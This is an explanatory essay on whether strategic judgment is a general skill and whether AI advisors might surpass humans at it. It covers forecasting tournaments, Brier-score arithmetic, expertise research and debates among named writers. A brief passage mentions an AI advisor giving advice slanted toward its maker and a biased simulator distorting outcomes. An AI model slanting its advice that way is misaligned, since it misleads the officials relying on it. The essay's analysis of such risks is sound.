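# Strategic judgment as a general skill, and whether AI advisors can exceed humans at it

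## What strategic judgment is and what is claimed for AI advisors

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well among courses of action when outcomes are uncertain and depend partly on what others do. Generals, chief executives and heads of government need it, and some are known for showing it in every role they take. People still disagree about whether it is one ability or several. The question now matters in practice because several researchers expect AI advisors to have more of it than any person does. An AI advisor here means an AI system that recommends or assesses courses of action when asked, and leaves the decision to the person or institution asking.

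Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose sanctions on a country that has massed troops on a neighbor's border. Its ministers need to estimate how likely an invasion is within six months if policy doesn't change. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often invasions have happened in comparable cases.

They also need an estimate of what sanctions would cause. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of invasion at 30% without sanctions and 24% with them. The case for sanctions rests on the six-point difference, but the government will see only what happens under the option it chooses. The 24% may be sound while the 30% is badly off, and then the advice would be wrong without anyone finding out. Past cases can also mislead, because governments tend to impose sanctions when war already looks likely. Sanctions and invasions may therefore occur together in the historical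 record even if sanctions prevent some wars.

The target might also respond by finding new buyers for its oil, cutting off gas exports, or invading early, before the sanctions take effect. Its choice depends partly on what it expects the sanctioning government to do next. Someone also has to come up with the options. A choice between "sanctions" and "nothing" leaves out a private threat or a freeze on the assets of a few officials, and good forecasts for the two listed options won't show that an unlisted one was better. Finally, the ministers have to decide how much a six-point reduction is worth in higher fuel bills at home and hardship for civilians abroad, which is a question about values.

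Forecasting skill, the lasting part of a forecaster's accuracy as distinct from luck, bears most directly on the predictive part of strategic judgment. Linch (2020), in *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, divided good judgment into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions with them, and thought forecasting related directly only to the models. Forecasting skill doesn't cover all of that part either, since a forecaster can score very well on questions nobody needed answered. One commenter put forecasting at perhaps 1% of good judgment and listed dozens of other components. Linch replied that many of them, such as knowing whom to trust, looked like parts of forecasting. Neither offered data. If the commenter is right, forecasting tournament results are of very little use in choosing who should advise a government.

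### Four levels of strategic question

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the 2026 essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, breaks strategic judgment down more systematically. It builds on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which separates reasoning about observed associations, about interventions and about counterfactuals. The essay adds a fourth level for new models of a situation.

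| Level | Question in the essay | The sanctions version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if X continues? | How likely is an invasion under present policy? |
| 2 | What happens if I do X? | How much would sanctions of a familiar kind lower that chance? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Would a measure that worked against a small economy work against this large one? |
| 4 | What model would make Z possible? | What new security arrangement would remove the reason to invade? |

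At level 1, a firm can hire staff because sales are rising, without knowing why. Level 2 requires knowing the cause. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with discount coupons buy more and conclude that everyone should get coupons. Closer analysis shows that coupons change only some customers' behavior, so a narrowly targeted campaign is enough.

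Scott Alexander gives a political example of the same trap in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026). A forecaster asked how likely the Democrats are to win if they nominate a socialist might say 90%, because such a nomination would suggest an economic crisis for which voters blame the incumbent party. But a moderate might still have been the stronger candidate in that crisis. A party choosing its nominee faces an intervention question. It needs to know what will happen if it takes a given action, rather than what tends to happen when that action is observed.

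Level 3 means applying a known cause in a new setting. For example, Apple had succeeded with its own chip designs in phones and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops. An example of level 4 is Sam Walton working out a new geographic arrangement of stores and supply, which became Walmart. Most of the evidence for a level 4 idea doesn't exist until somebody pays to try it.

The ladder is a classification, and nobody has shown that skill at one level predicts skill at the next. The essay mentions that competitors respond, but the ladder has no level for anticipating their reactions. That skill needs separate attention because the target's reply to sanctions can undermine an answer at any of the four levels.

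*Can AI Do Strategy?* has a second ladder for how much discretion organizations will give AI, from an analyst's role up to a chief executive's. An AI system's position on it depends on whether its owners can score its decisions, contain its errors, state what counts as success and assign responsibility when something goes wrong. The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable," rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Measurability also affects the evidence. People and machines are easiest to compare on Level 1 questions, because these resolve by themselves and anyone can score them, but the results are somewhat misleading as evidence about strategy as a whole.

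### Three claims inside "general skill"

Saying that someone has good judgment in general could mean several things. The most modest claim is that the person stays accurate over time within one field. To test this, researchers need to score many judgments by the same people in that field and check whether those who did well early tend to do well later. One impressive run isn't enough, because it could be luck. If 1,024 investors each make ten yes-or-no calls by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right.

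Shared ability means that people who do well in one domain also tend to do well in others. To test for it, researchers have to measure the same people in at least two domains, such as elections and company earnings, and luck in the scores will hide part of the pattern. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.3. A weak correlation from a short test is therefore poor evidence against shared ability. Even a strong correlation may not reflect a specifically strategic skill, because people who are more intelligent or put in more hours could do well in every domain.

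Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by practice or training in another, and correlations can't establish it. Good eyesight helps with both archery and birdwatching, so skill at the two may be correlated even though practicing archery doesn't teach anyone to identify birds. Evidence for transfer has to come from an experiment that trains some people in one domain and leaves others untrained, ideally at random, and then tests everyone in a different domain.

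For an AI advisor, shared ability across different kinds of question probably matters most. A government can check the advisor's record on questions that resolve within months, but that record helps it judge advice on a choice nobody can score only if advisors that do well on the first kind of question also tend to do well on the second. A pattern found among people may not hold among AI systems.

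### How the Brier score works

Most of the evidence on forecasting consists of Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

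Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the forecaster announces a probability q. The expected score is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which simplifies to (q − 0.8)² + 0.16 and is lowest when q is 0.8. Announcing either 1 or 0.6 raises the expected score by 0.04. A scoring rule with this property is called "strictly proper," and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* treats this as the Brier score's most important virtue.

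The remaining 0.16 comes from chance, which no forecaster could remove, so 0.16 is the best possible average on questions like this one. It is a poor average on questions whose answers were nearly certain. A score therefore means little on its own, and two forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions at about the same time.

Many earlier tournaments reported Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, because they added the squared errors for both outcomes, the event happening and the event not happening. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) gives the example of an 80% forecast of rain, which scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 when it rains. On this scale the same forecast scores 1.28 on a dry day, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. For yes-or-no questions the older figure is double the newer one, so a 0.3 from an old tournament is better than a 0.2 from a recent one, if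 the questions were equally hard.

Percentage differences between Brier scores stay the same when the scale changes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events, often reports that one group did some percentage better than another. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* concludes that he means the group's Brier score was lower by that percentage, not that the group was right that much more often. Because squared probabilities are hard to read, the Forecasting Research Institute now prefers a "Brier Index," which is (1 − √Brier) × 100%. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% on this index, one with perfect foresight scores 100%, and the 0.16 above becomes 60%.

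### Who makes the claim for AI advisors

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the most detailed account of what such advisors might do, in a July 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that AI would extend expert knowledge into what people now consider "a realm of subjective judgement," including foreign affairs, the intentions of other states and the political results of a legal maneuver.

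In the worked example, COVID-19, AI advisors to local officials in Wuhan recommend raising the alarm, and officials who follow that advice can cite it in their defense if superiors complain. In Washington, advisors point out that the Centers for Disease Control is blocking other laboratories' tests while its own is late. They argue for spending ten times as much on vaccines, and they tell the president which official to replace, or which regulation to cancel, to get the vaccine months sooner.

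Very little of this is level 1 prediction, because nearly every step concerns what would happen if somebody acted differently. When pressed on whether such things can be known at all, Shulman answered that some people already do better than others on these questions and that knowledge has grown as people have put more effort into it. This is a decent reason to expect room for improvement over the average official, but it doesn't show how much room there is above the best one. Shulman also allowed that answers in these fields might still not be very accurate in absolute terms.

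Shulman doesn't take trust for granted either. A regulator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, and hears a suggestion the maker would like, has good reason to doubt it. He proposes that rival parties train or audit their own models for predictive accuracy and see whether the answers agree. That would catch a planted bias, though models trained on similar data could also agree on the same mistake. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that for questions with no feedback, developers might have to train a model where feedback exists and hope the skill carries over. Shulman replied that some of these questions break down into others with checkable answers, which developers could use to discipline the model indirectly.

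Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, makes a related case for software that does the work of executives, policy analysts and public intellectuals. Gooen's sample questions include which public companies would be best off firing their chief executives. Gooen finds it plausible that developers could build systems "roughly twice as effective" as top human intellectuals and safer to take advice from, but doesn't say how effectiveness would be measured. Gooen argues partly that the most trusted analysts work from public information, which an AI system can also read, and partly that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, a figure given without a source. Gooen presents the essay as a collection of thoughts that should come before the hard data.

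Gooen is also more modest than Shulman about the payoff, guessing that a 20% improvement in a company's big-picture strategy might add only 0.5% to its profits. He suggests testing AIs on strategy games, forecasting, and predicting what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *6 potential misconceptions about AI intellectuals* also suggests having a later, more trusted AI grade today's advice. Predicting experts' conclusions could show that an AI matches the experts, but not that it surpasses them.

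*Design sketches*, published in February 2026 by the research organization Forethought, describes tools rather than a single advisor. One would let anyone type a question about the future and get an answer at the level of a superforecaster (roughly the top 2% of forecasters in a large tournament). It would write precise versions of the question, look up base rates and news, and return probabilities. Another would simulate hundreds of futures for a proposed action, with AI models playing the main actors and a "game master" model determining how events unfold. A third would use public information to infer the likely motives behind what politicians and companies do.

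Forethought makes its boldest claim about forecasting, the level 1 task. It writes that sufficiently good forecasting systems, which can learn from resolved questions, "might be better than any unaided human," to the point where consulting them becomes almost mandatory. Forethought is much more guarded about the simulator, which addresses whether to take action A or action B and is the tool closest to strategic judgment. The simulator has the weakest prospects of validation, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A bias in the game master would also distort everything after it.

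Agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them contributed to others' work. In the sketches, Forethought thanks Gooen for input and also thanks Ben Goldhaber. Forethought's earlier essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, credits many of its ideas to Shulman. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* imagines every government listening to trusted AI advisors and finding stable agreements as a result. Goldhaber assumes the advice will be good, but lists the difficulty of validating it among the reasons for doubt.

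*Research Highlights*, from the business school NYU Stern, states that AI "may already surpass human judgment in core strategic tasks." The claim is based on *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde had AI models and experienced people forecast which new ventures would succeed. The paper defines strategic foresight as the capacity to form accurate judgments about business outcomes before they happen. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that Csaszar has elsewhere used "foresight" to mean the ability to predict which courses of action will lead to better outcomes. Predicting which venture will succeed is a different task from telling its founder what to do, and the school's claim extends a result about the first to the second.

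### What "better than humans" could mean

The weakest claim is that an AI advisor is as good as a capable human advisor. A stronger claim is that it is better than the best individual, and the strongest is that it is better than the best organized team. Gooen's "top human intellectuals" and Forethought's "any unaided human" both compare AI with individuals. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the pseudonymous writer benwr compares it with teams, defining "strategically superhuman" agents as better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Such action includes persuading people and acquiring resources, so meeting this definition requires more than good advice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events.

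For a government, the right comparison for an AI advisor is usually a team, because governments already have ministries and intelligence agencies that pool what they know, some of it secret. Teams in the Good Judgment Project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, according to figures that AI Impacts collected, so an AI system could be more accurate than a good individual forecaster but less accurate than a team of them.

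Even the weakest version of the claim matters in practice, because AI advice can cost much less than human advice. Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes and charged $8. A panel of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A ministry that would never commission a panel for a routine decision could still benefit from a merely competent AI advisor.

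In summer 2026, Alexander judged from the evidence that the best AI forecasters and the best human ones were too close to tell apart. He also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause to which his own movement has committed money. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. He may be right about the question, but an official with a favored policy would find the same excuse just as easily, and a good average score on ordinary questions wouldn't show which of them was right to reject the forecast.

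## Theoretical reasons for and against a general skill and a human ceiling

An AI advisor can have better strategic judgment than any person only if the best human judgment can be improved on, and it can be better in every field only if good judgment transfers between fields. The arguments on both points come mostly from the psychology of expertise and the mathematics of prediction.

### Why good judgment might be general

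Some reasoning tools work on any question. Suppose 10% of comparable standoffs have ended in war, and a certain kind of troop movement is twice as common before wars as before peaceful endings. The odds of war start at 1 to 9, and the troop movement doubles them to 2 to 9, which is a 2 in 11 chance, or about 18%. The same arithmetic works for a drug trial or a merger. People who are comfortable with it, and who change their minds when the evidence changes, should have an advantage on almost any subject. Intelligence should help too, at least because it makes new subjects quicker to learn.

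People also make the same mistakes in many fields, so a habit that prevents one of these mistakes should be widely useful. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her grade average name one as exceptional as her early reading, although early reading only weakly predicts later grades. An investor who expects a company to repeat its best year is making the same error.

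Inconsistency is another general weakness. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and tried both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They were based only on the clinicians' judgments, but they always gave the same answer for the same evidence.

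People who know the rules don't always use them. In the first study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose bad sample sizes when they relied on intuition. So the rules may be general even if people often fail to apply them in a new setting. Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) summarizes an essay in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner expected better styles of thinking to improve predictions, but thought the ability to predict would probably stay sharply limited. The Good Judgment Project later found that more intelligent and open-minded forecasters tended to be more accurate.

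### Why it might not be

The troop-movement example depends on knowledge of armies, because skill with probabilities alone can't tell someone that this kind of movement is twice as common before wars.

Much of what experts know is specific to their field. Chess masters recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take strong players about a decade to learn. Klein's research team found that fire commanders usually considered a single course of action, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones. They then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs they used were the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who relied on those signs in an adult ward would do worse than one who had never learned them.

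Kahneman had long studied the failures of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it: the environment must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions. Confidence isn't a sign that the conditions hold, because people feel just as sure of a coherent story based on weak evidence.

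The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "kind" or "wicked" according to the feedback they give. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives Hogarth's example of a kind environment, meteorology, where forecasters get accurate and reliable feedback. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's example, retold by Kahneman and Klein, is an early 20th-century physician with a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and confirmed the hunches by spreading the disease.

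In a later paper, Hogarth and two colleagues distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned (quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). The environment is kind when the two match.

Strategy is wicked in most of these ways. A head of government may face only a few serious military crises in a career, and the results can take years to appear. Leaders never see what the rejected option would have done. They can also repeat the physician's mistake, since mobilizing against an expected attack may provoke it. People can still learn despite uncertainty. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a good environment for learning, because a player sees thousands of hands and the odds hold steady.

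Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. If skill varies this much between tasks within one profession, we can't assume that it carries over from business to war.

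Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, and ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their main evidence is Tetlock's long study of experts, published in 2005, in which experienced specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Their conclusion may be right for forecasts decades ahead. But the experts had also had little chance to learn from scored forecasts, so the study alone can't show whether they did poorly because the world was unpredictable or because they were untrained. It is even weaker evidence about questions that resolve within months.

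The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, where an answer comes to mind without deliberate thought, while using base rates and calculating probabilities is slow and deliberate. Deliberate methods do better relative to intuition where cues are weak. In about 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple statistical predictions beat human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, almost every time. So the general part of strategic judgment may consist largely of avoiding common errors, and insight into a particular situation may have to be learned separately in each field.

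An AI system can practice on far more past cases than any official will live through, which helps with Kahneman and Klein's second condition, enough practice to learn the environment's cues. More practice doesn't help with their first condition, that the environment has reliable cues to learn.

### The lowest possible Brier score

The 0.16 that a perfect forecaster still scores on events with an 80% chance is one case of a general rule. If q is the event's true chance and f the forecast, the expected score is

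q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term is the minimum error for any forecaster, and the second is the error the forecaster adds, which is the only part that can be reduced.

With q = 0.2 the floor is again 0.16. A forecaster who says 30% is off by ten percentage points and scores 0.17 on average. Removing that error would lower the score by only 0.01, or about 6%. A small difference in Brier scores can therefore reflect an error that most people would consider large, and it takes many questions to tell such a difference from luck.

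The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a secret report lets a forecaster split those 20% cases into two equal groups, one where the event never happens and one where it happens 40% of the time. Their floor is 0 in the first group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the second, for an average of 0.12. Without the report, a forecaster can do no better than 0.16, however clever they are. The report therefore lowers the floor by 0.04, four times the improvement from correcting the ten-point error.

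So q is the chance given certain information, and the ceiling depends on what information a forecaster has. An intelligence agency may have a lower floor than an AI system that reads only public sources, which in turn may have a lower floor than a person who has time for a tenth of those sources. Reasoning can have the same effect as new information. If the contents of the report could be worked out from published shipping records, a forecaster who did so would get to 0.12 without access to secret information.

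*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) quotes a related distinction from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who make the best-known case for a human ceiling. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, so the real chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurement settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because most of the uncertainty comes from things that haven't been decided yet, so further observation is unlikely to remove it.

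A claimed ceiling is hard to test because nobody can observe q for a one-off event. If the best forecasters average a score of 0.12 over a large set of questions, the lowest average achievable with their information is probably no higher than 0.12, but it could be 0.11 or 0.03. Finding out would require someone to score better than they did with the same information.

### Whether people are already close to the floor

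In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability is limited mainly by speed, which is why machines dominate chess, but that most real tasks don't need high-speed calculation. In many areas, they argue, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" and people are essentially near the limit. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

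In terms of the formula, they think q(1 − q) is large and (f − q)² is already small, but they don't estimate either. They also admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often the events happen). This matters a lot for their prediction, because an AI system could beat humans on calibration alone, without a deeper understanding of politics. If they don't count such wins against their prediction, it is hard to say what result would prove them wrong.

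In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves agrees about forecasting and cites *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote that tested prediction markets on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets did only slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models. Reeves thinks most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years.

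Reeves rejects the wider lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw, though. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, as it has at chess, and regards forecasting as an exception. In his view, concluding from AI's limits at forecasting that superintelligence is unlikely to matter would be like concluding it from a machine's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. If he is right, an AI advisor could reach the ceiling on prediction and still be much better than people at designing a policy.

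Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's sports data, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated the objection about sport. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, 37% of their data, and again found only a small advantage for the markets, but Alexander isn't convinced.

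Alexander's comparison shows that a limit found in sport can't simply be applied to geopolitics, but not how much room for improvement remains in geopolitics. Part of the professionals' 0.13 advantage over a constant 50% forecast comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, on which anyone sensible beats 50% by a wide margin. A constant 50% scores 0.25, so the professionals average about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that remaining error is unavoidable.

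Alexander guesses how far AI could surpass human forecasters, using a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If the best AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach at most 56. If it beats Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beat earlier professionals, it would reach 65. His highest figure, 85, is based on chess, where programs can now give a top player a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander calls much of this napkin math, and the chess figure assumes that world politics has as much undiscovered structure as chess, which has fixed rules.

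Alexander then asks what probability such an AI would give, on average, to an event that will happen when a market puts it at 50%. The answers are 54%, 56% and 62%. Even an average of 54% would take real skill. A forecaster could achieve it by sorting questions that the market puts at 50% into two equal groups, one in which 64% of the events happen and one in which 36% do. That would lower the Brier score by about 0.02. An average of 62% would mean groups at roughly 75% and 25%, and would lower the score by about 0.06. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond top humans.

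*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that people mistake their own limits for limits on what is possible. Human experts had reached about 40% accuracy at predicting protein structures when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and its advantage didn't come from speed. This is good evidence that experts who have stopped improving haven't necessarily reached the limit of what can be predicted. It is weaker evidence about elections, because a protein's structure is already settled when someone tries to predict it, whereas many voters are still undecided when forecasts are made.

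The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and that this will make claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. Greater intelligence could reduce the forecaster's error and get more out of the available information, but it couldn't reveal a decision that nobody has made yet, so some irreducible error would remain.

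Two other critics, Ren and Khoja (2025), gave a 60% chance in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. This is an easier test for AI than the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because the humans work without AI and needn't be in teams.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether AI will level off at the human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a tie on its own benchmark, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark lacks the sparse-data questions decision-makers ask. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals were still ahead on Metaculus. Both sides should also expect a tie at some point, one because AI would level off there and the other because AI would pass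 through the human level as it improves. Alexander expects Astral Codex Ten readers to have a good idea which side is right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have revised the prediction in 2026. In May, they used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to defend their views on jobs and the misuse of AI, but they didn't return to forecasting. They are expanding the essay of the same name into a book, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and may take up the question there.

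### What better accuracy is worth

Suppose a decision-maker faces a possible loss of 1 and can pay c to prevent it. Paying makes sense when the chance of the loss is greater than c, so someone who trusts the forecast probability f pays whenever f exceeds c. If they don't pay and the loss occurs, they lose 1 − c more than they would have by paying. If they pay and the loss would not have occurred anyway, they waste c.

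When the event happens, the waste comes from costs above f, and its average over all costs from 0 to 1 is (1 − f)²/2. When the event doesn't happen, the waste comes from costs below f and averages f²/2. Both averages are half the Brier score, so lowering the score by 0.02 saves an average of 1% of the stake per decision.

An advantage worth 1% of the stake is $100,000 on a $10 million decision, far more than the $8 Alexander paid for an AI forecast. On a $500 decision it is only $5, so the forecast isn't worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI won't "meaningfully" outperform trained people, if that means the gap would be hard to detect in a tournament, even if large institutions have good reason to pay for that small advantage.

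The 1% is an average over very different cases. If the forecast moves from 30% to 20%, only people whose cost of preventing the loss is between 0.2 and 0.3 will act differently. Someone who could prevent it for 0.05 would do so either way.

Averaging is most misleading for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance, a forecaster says 0.01%, and protection costs 0.1% of the amount at risk. The error adds only about 0.0001 to the forecaster's Brier score, so it would barely affect the results of a forecasting tournament. That increase corresponds to a loss of 0.005% of the amount at risk. But a decision-maker who relies on the forecast wrongly declines the protection and is worse off by 0.9% on average, about 180 times as much, or $9 billion if a trillion dollars is at risk.

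The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to the precaution. A government that reinforces one border crossing may move the attack to another. The money would then be wasted even if the government's forecast for the first crossing had been perfect.

Finally, the decision-maker here has only two options, both supplied by somebody else. Alexander expects that a forecaster good enough to beat the markets would also be better at crafting policy and at spotting dangers nobody has thought to ask about, but gives no evidence that these abilities go together. The early chess research that Kahneman and Klein describe gives some reason for caution. Mediocre players often didn't consider the best moves, so more accurate odds on the moves they did consider wouldn't have helped them find better ones. Masters saw the good moves quickly because they had learned many patterns from chess itself.

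## Human forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that with such wide disagreement, it was hard to say what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock started asking experts for probabilities so that he could score their forecasts later.

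### Experts inside and outside their specialty

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers forecasts that 284 professionals made between 1987 and 2003. The questions were about events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully or whether a coup would remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Most questions had three possible answers, roughly "no change", "more" and "less", so someone who knew nothing could give each a probability of one third.

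Many of the experts did worse than that, according to AI Impacts, and all of them did worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue.

Tetlock also asked the experts about subjects outside their specialty, and on average they were about as accurate there as within it. This casts doubt on the value of specialist knowledge in forecasting, but it isn't evidence that accuracy in different subjects depends on a shared ability. The two averages could be equal even if the experts who did best within their specialty did worst outside it.

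How forecasters thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they specialized in. "Hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ones. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing case for whatever their theory implied.

### The Good Judgment Project

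From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger tournament among five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won it every year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues analyzed the first two years in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. The volunteers were 83% male and 36 years old on average. On a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, they scored about as well as students at MIT. The project paid a flat fee to anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season, regardless of accuracy. The analysis covers 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts.

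IARPA chose the 199 questions. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012, and another was whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within about two months. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters could revise their answers at any time and skip questions, and they typically answered about 120. Their average Brier score was 0.30 on the older scale from 0 to 2, while assigning every option equal probability would have scored 0.53.

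Forecasters had picked different questions, so Mellers and colleagues compared them by measuring each score against other people's scores on the same question. After the first 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, whereas the gap would have closed if the early results had been luck.

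AI Impacts also reports that accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year.

It is surprising that 70% of superforecasters kept the title when scores correlate at only 0.65 between years. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies that only about 27% of the top 2% in one year will be there again the next. A likely reason is that the project put its new superforecasters into elite teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists those teams among five causes of the project's success. So the 70% probably reflects better working conditions as well as lasting skill. A lenient rule for keeping the superforecaster title could also have raised it.

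Working conditions may also have raised the 0.65 correlation slightly, because many ordinary forecasters stayed in the same team or training group for both years. Teams and training together explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Even if all of that 12% contributed to the correlation, removing it would leave a correlation of about 0.60, which is still strong for something as noisy as political forecasting.

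### What the accurate forecasters had in common

These are the correlations with accuracy that Mellers and colleagues found, with the signs turned round so that a higher number means better forecasts.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 |
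| Political knowledge tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | 0.10 |

The top row is easy to misread because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches, which gives people who revise their forecasts an advantage that has little to do with insight. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the benefit of updating disappeared, while the other relationships stayed strong. Updating still matters to anyone hiring a forecaster, since a decision-maker wants the revised forecast too.

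Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained only about 10% of the variation between forecasters. Also accounting for teams, training, updating and deliberation time raised this to about 41%. Whether forecasters called themselves foxes or hedgehogs predicted very little, although this was a single question put to an unusually thoughtful group. Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. Scores on the main intelligence test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50, as we'd expect if practice partly makes up for lower ability.

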